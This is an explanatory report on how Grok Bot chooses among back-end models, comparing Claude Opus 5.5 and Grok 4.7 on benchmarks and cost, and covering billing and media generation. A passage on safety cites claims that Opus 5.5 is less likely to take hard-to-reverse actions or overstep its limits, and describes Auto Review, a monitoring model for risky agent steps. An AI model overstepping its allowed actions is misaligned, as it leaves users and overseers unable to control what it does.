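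A user can start a request by writing or speaking to a Bot in the app, by messaging a Team Bot in Slack, or by tagging Grok Bot's account on X. Work can also start without the user, when a routine runs or another Bot hands over a job. The desktop and phone apps send each request to Cursor's servers, which select the model, so the company can change the routing without updating the app.

Routines are hard to route because the same instruction can lead to different work. The support Bot that McAteer set up checks for new tickets every fifteen minutes, or 96 times a day. Most checks may find nothing, and one may find an angry customer with a complicated billing fault. A router that used only the instruction would treat all 96 runs alike. To save money on the empty checks without giving the complaint to a weak model, it would have to choose a model again after the Bot had checked for tickets.

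It is unclear whether Grok Bot can switch models during a task. SpaceXSI writes in its FAQ that Grok Bot picks a model "for each task" and that the choice can differ "from one request to the next", but it doesn't define "task" or "request". xAI's security page uses "model request" for a single call to a model, and an agent may make many calls during one task. If the router chooses at every call, several models could work on the same task, and each switch could mean paying full price to read the history again. If it chooses once per task, the first choice matters much more, because the router makes it when it has the least information about the work.

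### Two rules that can disagree

Under Musk's rule, which Dellinger quotes, small, fast models answer simple questions and large models answer complex ones. Musk did not say how complex a question must be to go to a large model.

Under the rule in the FAQ, which has no tiers, Grok Bot uses whichever model is most likely to deliver the best outcome. Users cannot ask for a particular model or ask to avoid one. An earlier copy of the FAQ from SpaceXSI doesn't mention model choice, but it does mention Team Bots, which came out in late September, so the company probably added the rule between then and November 12.

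The two rules can send the same question to different models. Suppose a small model answers 97 of 100 simple questions correctly and a large one answers 99. The FAQ's rule picks the large model because it is slightly more likely to be right, while Musk's rule picks the small one. If the small model gets 40 of 100 complex questions right and the large one gets 80, both rules pick the large model.

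The formula for predictive routers shows how one system could come close to both. If the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large one costs 10, the large model is worth using only when its gain in quality is greater than 9λ, where λ is the weight the operator puts on cost. The gain is 0.02 on simple questions and 0.40 on complex ones.

| Weight on cost (λ) | Simple questions | Complex questions |
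|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.002 | Large model | Large model |
| Between about 0.002 and 0.044 | Small model | Large model |
| Above about 0.044 | Small model | Small model |

The top row applies the FAQ's rule literally, and the middle row applies Musk's. Musk may have been describing, in plain language, a router that gives some weight to cost or speed. In this example, that router would give users two more wrong answers per hundred simple questions in exchange for lower cost or faster replies. The FAQ doesn't define "outcome", so SpaceXSI could answer that a fast reply is part of a good outcome.

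The rules can also conflict on hard tasks. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot's harness, so the model might handle a long job in the Bot's browser better than a larger model without that training. The FAQ's rule would then favor Grok 4.7, while a rule based on size would not. If Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 both count as large, Musk's rule does not help choose between them.

According to Musk's wording, the complexity of the answer determines which model gets the task, so the router has to predict that complexity before there is an answer. A short, plain question such as "Why did sales fall in March?" might require a Bot to go through a year of spreadsheets.

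The FAQ is a better guide to current practice than Musk's post because it is newer and the company maintains it for customers. Neither the FAQ nor the security page repeats the split between small and large models.

### If the first choice fails

SpaceXSI has not documented a fallback for Grok Bot. If Anthropic's service is down or overloaded, Grok Bot might try again, switch to a Grok model or report an error. The company also doesn't explain what happens when a model refuses a request that another model might accept.

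Cursor's help page on available models gives more detail about a different router, Cursor Router, which chooses models for people who work in Cursor itself. On enterprise plans, if an administrator has blocked a model, Cursor Router skips it and falls back to an allowed one when possible. This fallback applies to blocked models, not to models that fail, and Grok Bot does not follow a team's list of allowed models. Cursor Router also has a setting called "optimize_for" and a Cost mode, so its users seem to have some control over how much price matters. The Grok Bot FAQ mentions no similar control.

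Cursor also selects the model for Grok Bot, but neither the FAQ nor the security page says that both products use the same router.

Cost mode is the successor to Cursor's Auto setting. A user in the forum thread *Which Models used in Auto mode?* quotes Cursor's description of Auto, which selects a premium model for its fit with the task and for "the highest reliability based on current demand". By that description, Auto could pass over a model under heavy load even if the model hadn't failed. A service like Grok Bot has good reason to consider demand too, because it depends on several outside companies, but SpaceXSI doesn't mention demand in its rule.

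According to the company's documentation, when a user on one of the older Cursor plans runs out of weekly usage, Grok Bot stops until the allowance resets, unless the user has turned on paid extra usage. It doesn't switch to a cheaper model, whereas ChatGPT did when GPT-5 users reached their limit.

### Tools, checks and the answer

Once a Bot has a model, it works in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running a command. The software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next step. For a connected app such as Gmail, Cursor's servers hold the credential, and the model sees only what the app returns. The user should therefore not have to sign in again when the back-end model changes.

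A second model may check the first one's actions. xAI describes Auto Review as an independent model that evaluates risky steps before they run, including commands, actions in connected apps, changes to routines and the launch of cloud agents. It can allow a step, block it or ask the user. Users can also write "Ask first" rules, which always stop the actions they describe. The company saves these rules to the user's account, so they should apply whichever back-end model proposed the action. Auto Review does not cover some actions, such as changes to a Bot's memory. SpaceXSI does not name the model behind Auto Review, so one of its own models or another company's could be checking Opus 5.5's actions even if every Bot ran on Opus.

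If a step needs approval in a chat the user has open, the request stays pending until the user answers. The finished work then appears in the conversation without the name of the model that did it.

### Cloud agents have their own model setting

A Bot can hand programming work to a cloud agent, and there the user can choose the model. In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a post on Cursor's forum, HarryMunro asked whose account these agents belong to and whether users can set their model. Colin, a staff member, replied that the agents run in the user's own Cursor account, where the user can see and manage them alongside agents started by hand. If the Bot does not name a model, the agent uses the default from the user's cloud agent settings. The user can also tell the Bot which model to use, and the Bot passes that on.

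Naming a model in an instruction can therefore work for one task and not for another. "Use Opus 5.5 to fix the login page" sets the model for the cloud agent, but "Use Opus 5.5 to write to the landlord" doesn't affect which model is used, because the Bot writes the letter itself.

HarryMunro had used Grok Bot for a week and mentioned that the company was in the middle of a merger, so the exchange probably dates from around August, when SpaceX bought Cursor. Cursor already offered models from several companies, so a Grok Bot user could probably have had Claude write code before October 7 by naming it for a cloud agent. That day, Musk announced a change to the model behind the Bot itself, which users had never been able to choose.

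Colin also explained that cloud agents counted against the Cursor plan's allowance, while conversations with the Bot counted against a separate one. On the X subscription, both count against the same weekly allowance.

### One feature request through both layers

Extending akshaya's example of a feature request from a customer call shows where the two layers meet. Suppose a customer asks a product manager for a way to export invoices as a spreadsheet. The manager asks a Bot to write a requirements document, which sets out what the feature must do, and then to have the feature built.

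| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The app sends the manager's message to Cursor's servers | Documented |
| Cursor's servers choose a model for the Bot | Documented |
| That model is Opus 5.5 | Stated by staff in October; unknown for any given request |
| The Bot reads the call notes and old support tickets through connected apps or its browser | Documented |
| The same model stays on the job while the Bot writes the document | Unknown |
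| Auto Review can check the launch of a cloud agent | Documented |
| The cloud agent works in the manager's Cursor account, on the default model or one the manager named | Stated by staff |
| The Bot reports back in the chat | Documented |
| The model that wrote the document also writes the report | Unknown |

The manager controls the model only for the code, which may not be the most important part of this job. If the model that writes the document leaves out that exported invoices must show sales tax, even an excellent coding model may follow the document and build an export that omits the tax. The manager should read the document before the cloud agent starts, and can write an "Ask first" rule for launching cloud agents to ensure there is time to read it.

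A manager who cares which model writes the document could probably ask the cloud agent to write it as a file stored with the code. The model the manager named would then write both the code and the document. This would be clumsy for a letter or a calendar invitation but reasonable for a document that belongs with a program.

The router's choice is harder than the manager's. A good requirements document depends on what the Bot finds in the notes and tickets, which may include a complaint that contradicts the customer's request. The message is only a sentence or two long, and its first part could look like an ordinary writing job. If the router chose a model before the Bot read the notes and tickets, it could not take such a contradiction into account.

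### Whether all Bots run on Opus 5.5

lauren's statement that all Bots run on Opus 5.5, which 송 reported, does not fit the November FAQ, which also allows SpaceXSI's own models. Both could be accurate if Opus 5.5 reached every Bot first and the choice among models came later. The late appearance of the rule in the FAQ is consistent with that order, and so is Musk's use of the future tense, since the sorting of questions would still have been to come in October.

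The router may also have been working from the start and nearly always chosen Opus 5.5. Lu and colleagues found that the best routers they tested had mostly learned which models are strong in general. A router that did the same and ignored cost would send almost every task to the model it rated highest. "All Bots run on Opus 5.5" and the FAQ would then both be fair descriptions, the first of the result and the second of the method. But such a router would rarely use the small, fast models that Musk promised.

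If lauren meant only the model in charge of each Bot, small models could still do the simple parts of a job, including outside cloud agents. According to xAI's security page, a Bot can also start subagents, which are separate helpers, but the page doesn't specify which models they use.

These explanations imply very different shares of the work for Claude in December. If the choice among models was added later, Claude's share could have fallen far since October. If the router was there from the start and nearly always chose Opus 5.5, the share could still be close to 100 percent. SpaceXSI could resolve this by publishing the share of requests that goes to each model. Until it does, "Grok Bot runs on Claude" reasonably summarizes what staff said in October, but it is weak evidence that Claude wrote any particular answer.

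### What SpaceXSI has not disclosed

SpaceXSI has told users less about its router than OpenAI did about the one in GPT-5. It has not disclosed:

- **What makes the choice.** It happens on Cursor's servers, but the mechanism could be a list of rules, a small trained model or a large language model that reads the request first.
- **What counts as the best outcome.** A correct answer, a satisfied user and a finished task are different targets, and a router trained on one can do badly on another.
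- **How much cost matters.** A user pays the same per token when a task goes to Opus 5.5, so SpaceXSI has its own reason to care about the price of each model, but it has not said how much weight price gets.
- **Which models are available, and how often Grok Bot uses each.** xAI's security page warns that the mix can change and that the company guarantees no fixed set of vendors.
- **How well the routing works.** The company has not published a comparison between the router and Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7 working alone on the same tasks.

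The most important missing test is a comparison of the router with each model used alone. Several routers in the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues did worse than the best single model, so choosing among many models does not guarantee better work. The company could give a few hundred past tasks to the router and to each model alone, then have people grade the results without knowing which system produced them. It could do this without revealing how the router works.

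### When the model changes between requests

When Monday's report reads differently from Friday's, a Grok Bot user can't tell whether the model changed. The same model may have written both, since language models can vary their answers to the same request. The best available evidence on how users experience a switch comes from Cursor's code editor, which shows users which model they are using and lets them choose it.

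In the forum thread *Sloppy Cursor GROK 4.5*, a user complained that Cursor had switched them from Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to Grok 4.5 and had become slow and sloppy, repeatedly asking them to retry. The reply explained that a promotion had made Grok 4.5 the default for new chats, even for people who had been using Sonnet. A reply in a second thread, *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, said that a bug could also override a user's chosen model and turn Grok back on after the user had disabled it. Cursor ended the promotion. The user who had followed the suggested fix wrote that the editor was still switching them to Grok, apparently only when they chose another company's model.

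This is weak evidence about the quality of Grok 4.5. The first user did not compare the two models on the same task, and thought the retries looked like a lost network connection. But both users could see that the model had changed and could report it by name. A similar fault in Grok Bot would be much harder to spot. The promotion shows that Cursor has steered people toward Grok for commercial reasons, but it doesn't show that Grok Bot's router does the same.

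A Bot should keep its memory and files when Grok Bot changes models, so the new model does not start from nothing. But two models can follow the same preference differently. A Bot with the saved preference "keep replies short" might write two sentences with one model and two paragraphs with another.

Refusals may also vary by model. Companies set different limits on what their models will do, and according to xAI's security page, outside providers may run their own checks for abuse and safety. For example, a weekly routine that summarizes reports of online fraud could work for a month and then fail because the router sent it to a model with stricter limits. The user would have no obvious way to explain the refusal, since the instruction and the kind of material would be the same as before.

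SpaceXSI advises users to test a skill, its name for a set of instructions, on a real task before turning it into a routine. This is sensible, but a test covers only the model that ran it. If a routine sends invoices to customers, one good trial is not enough to let it run unsupervised, because a different model may prepare next week's invoices. An "Ask first" rule for sending is safer because the Bot must get the user's approval whichever model prepared the invoice.

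## Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 compared, and who pays for the difference

If Grok Bot uses the model most likely to give the best outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 should do better than Grok 4.7 on at least some tasks. Published test results mostly support this, but they don't identify Opus 5.5 as the single best model for office work. At list prices, Opus 5.5 costs two to three times as much per token as Grok 4.7. SpaceXSI says users pay no more per token when a task goes to Claude, so either SpaceXSI or Anthropic must cover any extra cost per token.

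### Two models released a day apart

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the next day. Musk's announcement came about two weeks later.

*Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes a larger model than Grok 4.6, trained for longer on harder problems, many of which take hours to finish. SpaceXAI says the model is better at checking its own work, and advertises it as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price. The announcement has no results for Opus 5.5, which was not out yet, but it has results for Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's more expensive line. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so Fable's scores are a rough stand-in for those of Opus 5.5.

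| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hours of work in a terminal | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 1,657 | 1,678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% |
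| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 62.1% |

The AA-Briefcase scores are Elo ratings, so the gap between two scores predicts how often one model would beat the other. A 21-point gap means Fable 5.1 would win only about 53 percent of the time. The gap in terminal work is much bigger.

SpaceXAI picked these seven tests, and one of them, CursorBench, comes from a company that SpaceX now owns. Even so, Fable 5.1 scored higher on four. Grok 4.7's best result relative to Fable is in legal work, but it still failed about four in five legal tasks. Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, estimates that a team should plan for roughly five attempts per success, so Grok's lead would be of little use to someone who needs a contract reviewed correctly the first time.

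Anthropic's phrase "most work" also allows exceptions, so the table can't show which model is better on any one of these tests. But it suggests that in late September the two were close on office projects and Claude was well ahead on long terminal jobs.

### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. In the October 27 version, Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and the next model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. Grok 4.7, if it was ranked, therefore scored 50 or less, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5.

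Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives Grok 4.7's predecessor 31 points on a slightly later version of the same index. Grok 4.7 would have to improve on that score by 27 points to match Opus 5.5.

The two models can also be compared on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Opus 5.5 scored 48. For Grok 4.7, Cross relays two figures from Artificial Analysis, 47 percent accuracy and a 29 percent hallucination rate. If that rate is the share of all questions that Grok answered wrongly, its score would be 47 − 29 = 18. If it is the share of the 53 percent that Grok didn't get right, Grok answered about 15 percent of all questions wrongly and its score would be about 32. Either way, Opus 5.5 did clearly better. Artificial Analysis revised the test between the two results, but the revision lowered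 scores by only about two points on average, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Artificial Analysis tests coding with FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 tasks from open-source projects. Graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Opus 5.5 led with 46 percent, four points ahead of three other models.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not lead in the tests closest to what a Bot does. Gemini 4 Argon came first in AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out workflows in business software, and Muse Wonder Full came first in a test of reading long professional documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-range model, led AA-Briefcase. When Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase to the index in September, it said that each project in the test has many linked tasks and thousands of files, and would take a professional several weeks.

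Sonnet 5.5's rating on AA-Briefcase was 1,812, 155 points above the rating SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.7. If the scale did not shift between September and October, a gap that size means Sonnet should win about 71 percent of the time. So there is decent evidence that a Claude model was the better choice for office work, though it is stronger for Sonnet than for Opus.

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6, but that may not mean it finishes tasks quickly. Artificial Analysis timed Grok 4.6 at 12.8 minutes per task, slightly slower than the median of 11.7 minutes for comparable models. A model can write each token quickly and still take a long time to finish if it uses many tokens to reach the answer.

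### How the comparison shifted

In July, three months before the announcement, Musk presented Grok 4.5 as a cheaper substitute for Claude. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". He was referring to Claude Opus 4.8.

That claim was optimistic, but Grok did come close in August, when Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. Grok also cost less than half as much per token. On the October index, Grok 4.6's score fell to 31. Much of that drop comes from harder tests, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but Grok 4.6 also lost ground to its rivals. In August it was level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, and on the October index it was below the median for comparable models.

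Opus 5.5 was therefore a reasonable choice in early October, and a better one than Opus 5 would have been in August. Performance doesn't explain why Musk named it rather than an OpenAI model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower than Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, which would make it attractive for any router that considers price. Musk's phrase "other leading APIs" could include OpenAI, but he didn't mention it.

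### Opus 5.5 is not always the best Claude

Going by the AA-Briefcase results, a router that always picked the model with the best outcome, as promised, would send long office projects to another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5.5, rather than to Opus 5.5.

SpaceXSI's FAQ names only Opus 5.5, but it doesn't give a full list of models, so Grok Bot may use Sonnet as well. For an ordinary email or spreadsheet, the user might not notice a difference between the two.

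The effort setting may matter even more. Effort is how much a model reasons and checks while it works, and higher effort uses more tokens. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October index at the maximum setting but only 35 at the lowest. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36 at maximum effort. A system running on Opus 5.5 could therefore top the ranking or score slightly below Haiku at maximum effort, depending on the setting. SpaceXSI doesn't say which setting Grok Bot uses.

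Carefulness also matters when an agent can send email and spend money. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its limits, which would be valuable in Grok Bot because a Bot may make payments without asking. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the test. SpaceXAI also makes safety claims for Grok 4.7, including its best results so far on refusals. The two companies used different tests, so these claims don't show which model would be safer managing an inbox.

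### What one job costs at list price

Grok 4.7 starts at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to SpaceXAI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. These prices are for developers who use the models through an API.

Suppose a Bot goes through a year of supplier emails and contracts to find overcharges. Over many steps it reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. Without any discount for cached text, the job costs:

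| | Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million input tokens | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| 100,000 output tokens | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | $10.00 | $4.60 |

Claude costs $5.40 more than Grok, or a little over twice as much. The gap was wider over the summer, when Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 5 and the same job would have cost $12.50.

Caching changes the cost comparison considerably because an agent rereads the same history at every step. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read cached text and $5 per million to process new text and store it in the cache. Grok 4.6 had a 75 percent cache discount, which works out to $0.50 per million. If Grok 4.7 keeps that discount, reading cached text costs less with Claude than with Grok 4.7.

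If 1.8 million of the 2 million input tokens come from the cache, the task costs $3.36 with Opus 5.5 ($0.36 for cached text, $1.00 for new text and $2.00 for output) and $1.90 with Grok 4.7 ($0.90, $0.40 and $0.60). The gap shrinks from $5.40 to $1.46.

Grok's list price may also be higher for long inputs. In a note on Grok 4.5, the software engineer Osmani pointed out that the $2 and $6 rates applied only below 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model takes in at once, and doubled above that. SpaceXAI lists Grok 4.7 as "starting at" $2 and $6, so a similar rule may apply. If it does, and every step of the supplier job went over the limit, the job would cost $9.20 on Grok 4.7 without caching, nearly as much as on Opus 5.5. The fast version of Grok 4.7 also costs double.

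### Price per token and price per job

The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they probably wouldn't. At the basic rates, Grok 4.7 costs more than Opus 5.5 if it uses more than about 2.2 times as many tokens for the same job.

According to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 costs roughly twice as much per task as Grok 4.6 at the highest effort setting, because it writes much more at the same price per token. Grok 4.6 was already expensive for its results. On the October index, it scored 31 at very high effort and cost $4.68 per task, while Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 and cost $0.98, about a fifth as much.

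Most of Grok 4.6's cost in that test probably came from reading. It read about 57 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 20 in the supplier job. For an agent that reads this much, the price of cached text can matter more than the output price that companies announce.

Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at maximum effort, ten times as much as at low effort. Anthropic advertises a 40 percent saving over Opus 5 on typical work. Opus 5.5's token price is 20 percent lower, so a 40 percent saving would also require using about a quarter fewer tokens, or a somewhat smaller reduction once cheaper caching is counted. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that the saving holds at the default setting, but that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

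Switching to Sonnet 5.5 might not be cheaper either. *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis first tested the model in September, it used more output tokens per task than any other model the company had measured.

All these costs per task are at API prices. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* notes that many people use coding agents through a subscription and pay quite different amounts. Grok Bot's users also pay by subscription.

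### What users pay

Grok Bot has no subscription of its own. New customers get it with The X Subscription, and earlier customers may still have one of the older Cursor plans, which SpaceXSI calls legacy plans. The two work differently:

| | The X Subscription | Legacy Cursor plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with Grok Bot | Premium, Super and Ultra | Pro, Pro+, Ultra and self-serve Teams |
| Included usage | A weekly pool shared with Cursor and the Grok apps | A weekly limit for Grok Bot |
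| Usage beyond that | Prepaid credit | On-demand usage, billed through Cursor |
| How to avoid extra charges | Leave Auto Top-up off or set a monthly limit | Turn off on-demand usage or set a monthly cap |

Large companies on Cursor Enterprise arrange their terms with an account team.

Because the pool is shared, a busy Bot can use up the allowance its owner wanted for coding or chatting with Grok. SpaceXSI's FAQ compares the pools' sizes (Super and Ultra have larger ones than Premium, for example) but doesn't give them in tokens or dollars.

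Legacy Teams customers have more reason to check their settings, because on-demand usage is on by default. If an employee's Bot reaches its weekly limit overnight, it can keep working at the employer's expense. A monthly cap limits the charges, but it doesn't stop a Bot in the middle of a run, so the bill can slightly exceed the cap.

People with a legacy Cursor plan can also link a SuperGrok or X Premium+ subscription. Grok Bot then uses the larger of the two allowances, not their sum, and they still pay for both subscriptions. Cursor Pro and the basic SuperGrok plan are on the same tier, so someone who adds basic SuperGrok to Pro gets no extra Grok Bot usage. Each link is permanent unless support moves it.

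Some accounts can try Grok Bot free for seven days, with a limited credit. SpaceXSI warns that one big task can use all of it. Agent steps and tokens determine how much credit a task uses, so one message that starts a long job may use more than dozens of short questions.

### What happens to the bill when a task goes to Claude

Some earlier reports said the company's guidance was to bill by the model that served the request. Under that rule, the supplier job would use up a customer's allowance about twice as fast on Opus 5.5 as on Grok 4.7, if the rates followed list prices. The customer would pay for the router's choice of model, which they couldn't see or refuse.

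That conflicts with the November 12 FAQ, under which the price per token stays the same when a task goes to Opus 5.5. Either the company changed its policy or the earlier reports described it incorrectly. The FAQ is the newer and more direct source.

The promise covers the price per token but not the number of tokens a job uses. SpaceXSI says how fast people use their allowance depends on the kind of work and how much effort each task takes. Suppose it charges $5 per million tokens whichever model does the work. The supplier job, which uses 2.1 million tokens, would cost $10.50. If another model took 3 million tokens to do the same job, the user would pay $15.

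SpaceXSI therefore pays more when a model's tokens are more expensive, and the user's allowance runs out sooner when a model uses more tokens. A router could save the company money by choosing a model with cheap tokens that needs a lot of them, which would use up the user's allowance faster. There is no evidence that Grok Bot's router does this, but users would find it hard to detect because their usage and spending pages show only "Grok Bot usage", without the provider or model.

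### Does SpaceX subsidize Claude?

The claim that the platform covers the extra cost of Opus 5.5 appears in *Grok Bot 免费开放 Opus 5.5 直连，马斯克用"算力补贴"砸开第三方模型付费墙*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. According to the headline, Musk is using "compute subsidies" to break through the paywall around other companies' models. The article's support for this is a comment from an unnamed person, who argues that Opus 5.5 costs far more than Grok's own models, so the platform loses more money the more people use it.

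The article also calls access to Opus 5.5 free. Grok Bot required a paid plan except during trials, so "free" can only mean that subscribers paid nothing extra for Claude.

The commenter's reasoning is sensible as far as it goes. The user pays the same per token either way, and Opus 5.5 has the higher list price. But whether SpaceXSI loses money on a Claude task depends on what it charges the user and what it pays Anthropic, and the FAQ gives neither figure. A large customer may well get a discount. Here is the supplier job again, with two possible charges to the user and two possible prices from Anthropic, leaving out caching and the cost of the Bot's cloud computer:

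| SpaceXSI charges the user | It pays the list price ($10) | It gets 30 percent off ($7) |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | Loses $2 | Makes $1 |
| $12 | Makes $2 | Makes $5 |

Only one of the four cases is a subsidy in the ordinary sense of selling something below cost. SpaceX also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, and if the companies offset one price against the other, an outsider could not work out Claude's real cost from the price list.

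In August the cheapest plan with Grok Bot cost $20 a month. Without caching, that would pay for two supplier jobs on Opus 5.5 at list price, or four on Grok 4.7. A subscriber who runs a supplier job every week could cost SpaceXSI more than they pay, while one who only sorts a few emails would cost it very little. The company could lose money on its heaviest users, even with Grok models, and still profit overall.

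SpaceXSI probably makes less on a task when Claude does it than when Grok does. It has to pay Anthropic for Claude, whereas for Grok it pays only to run its own model, which presumably costs less than the price it charges outside developers. This depends on how many tokens each model needs and whether SpaceXSI could have earned more by using its chips for something else.

If so, SpaceXSI has a reason to cut back on Claude as Grok Bot grows. 华尔街见闻 cites unnamed industry analysts who expect this. They describe the present arrangement as an early push for users that could end in a shorter list of models. Opus 5.5 was still in the FAQ five weeks after Musk's announcement. The company could save money without removing it by sending Claude fewer tasks or lowering the effort setting, while keeping the promised price per token.

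## Images from Midjourney and music from Suno

Ordinary language models can't make the café owner's jingle, whatever their quality or cost, because they don't output audio. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) for developers list Grok 4.7 as a model that reads text and images but writes only text, so it cannot produce a usable recording by itself.

A language model still has to interpret the request, write a prompt for the generator, call it, save the file and decide whether the result is good enough. SpaceXAI documented this arrangement for developers in August. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) describes a built-in tool that lets Grok generate and edit images during a conversation by calling Grok Imagine, the company's own image and video generator. If Grok Bot works similarly, a jingle depends on two models, and a vague prompt from the language model could lead to a poor jingle even if the music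 generator is very good.

The output type is also not enough to choose a model when two models produce the same medium. Midjourney and Grok Imagine both make images, so the café owner's poster raises the same problem as the opening-day announcement. The poster may even be harder to route, because there is no right answer to grade it against. Records of which pictures people preferred would help, but two café owners can want quite different posters.

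### The routes Grok Bot documents

A request for something visual doesn't always go to an image generator. xAI's *Files and results*, a Grok Bot help page last updated on November 19, describes several routes:

| Request | What the Bot does |
|---|---|
| An invented scene, or a new picture based on the user's photos | Creates an image |
| What a real person, place or product looks like | Looks for a real photo |
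| A chart, plot or table | Builds a page, such as a report or dashboard |
| A live scene, or a still photo brought to life | Creates a video |
| A title card, slideshow or app demo | Doesn't use video creation, which is unsuited to these |
| A song | No route described |

If the Bot can't find a real photo, it tells the user instead of inventing one. This is sensible because an invented picture of a real product could mislead a buyer.

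These rules are more specific than anything SpaceXSI has published about choosing between language models, but they specify a type of tool without identifying its supplier.

### Neither outside service is confirmed

Musk didn't say specifically in his October 7 post what Grok Bot would use Midjourney or Suno for, and staff mentioned only Opus 5.5 in the posts that followed. On its files page, xAI gives detailed limits for images and videos but doesn't mention Midjourney, Suno or music creation. None of these sources shows Grok Bot producing a Midjourney image or a Suno song.

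The developer release notes don't mention Midjourney or Suno either, but that matters less because those notes cover what SpaceXSI sells to other software companies. The list of sub-processors is a better place to look, because SpaceXSI says only providers on it can process customers' data. Midjourney and Suno should therefore be listed if Grok Bot sends them requests. A listing would show that SpaceXSI may use a provider, but not how often it does.

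Grok Imagine is the most likely video generator. Grok Bot can make a clip from a description, from an image used as the first frame, or from reference images that show how people and objects should look. The release notes list the same three methods for Grok Imagine's video model. But Grok Bot also accepts separate images for the start and end of a clip, which the notes don't mention, and its clips are limited to 720p, while Grok Imagine can make some kinds of video at 1080p. SpaceXSI may have put its own limits on Grok Imagine, or it may be using another generator.

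Musk's phrase "back end model" suggests that SpaceX would pay Midjourney and Suno and call their models in the background. A Bot could get their output in other ways. xAI's *Teams and enterprises* distinguishes model providers, which receive prompts, from outside services that a Bot reaches through connected apps. A connected app usually requires the user's own account. A Bot can also open a website in its browser, so a Suno subscriber could sign in there and have the Bot make a song.

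To count as evidence of routing, a user report of "Suno in Grok Bot" would need to say whether the user had signed in to Suno, because if so, the Bot was only operating a website. Using the Bot this way is also risky because a site's terms may forbid automated use, as Midjourney's did in 2025.

Anthropic sells self-service API access to Claude, but in 2025 neither Midjourney nor Suno offered this to the general public. Both did make private agreements with large companies: Microsoft added Suno to its Copilot chatbot in December 2023, Amazon announced a Suno feature for its Alexa+ assistant in February 2025, and Meta said in August 2025 that it would license Midjourney's technology. SpaceX could have made a similar agreement with either company, whether or not they have since opened an API to everyone. Musk's reference to "other leading APIs" implies that SpaceX has access to both, but he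 did not give the terms.

### Making a thirty-second video

Suppose the café owner wants a thirty-second video for opening day, with a script, a cover image and a soundtrack. Some of the steps are documented for Grok Bot, and the rest are how people usually make such videos with AI tools.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bot writes the script as a document | Documented |
| The language model turns each scene into a prompt | General practice |
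| An image generator makes the cover | Documented, but the generator is unnamed |
| A video generator makes the clips | Documented, but the generator is unnamed |
| Suno makes the soundtrack | Named by Musk, with no documented route |
| The Bot sends the images and clips to the chat and keeps them in its Library | Documented |
| Editing software joins the clips and adds the music and captions | General practice |
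| A model or a person checks the finished video | General practice |

The owner has to choose the video's shape early. A clip that starts from an image keeps that image's shape unless the user asks for another, so a video for phones should start with a tall cover.

Clips last up to fifteen seconds, so the video needs at least two, or five at the default length of six seconds. The owner can hide the join between two clips by supplying a picture of the finished counter as the last frame of one and the first frame of the next. xAI warns that creating a video can take a few minutes, so it makes sense to approve the script and cover before asking for any clips, when a wrong address in the script is much quicker to fix.

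The caption "Open Saturday at 8" belongs in the editing step because Grok Bot's video creation isn't meant for exact text, exact timing or brand assets such as a logo. The Bot has a cloud computer with a command line, so it could probably add the caption and join the clips with ordinary editing software, but the files page doesn't describe this.

Sound is the weakest part of the process. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 could already make video with audio. But if each clip has its own sound, the music may change abruptly between clips. A separate music generator would help by making one track for the whole video. For now, the owner can attach a recording they have permission to use and ask the Bot to add it.

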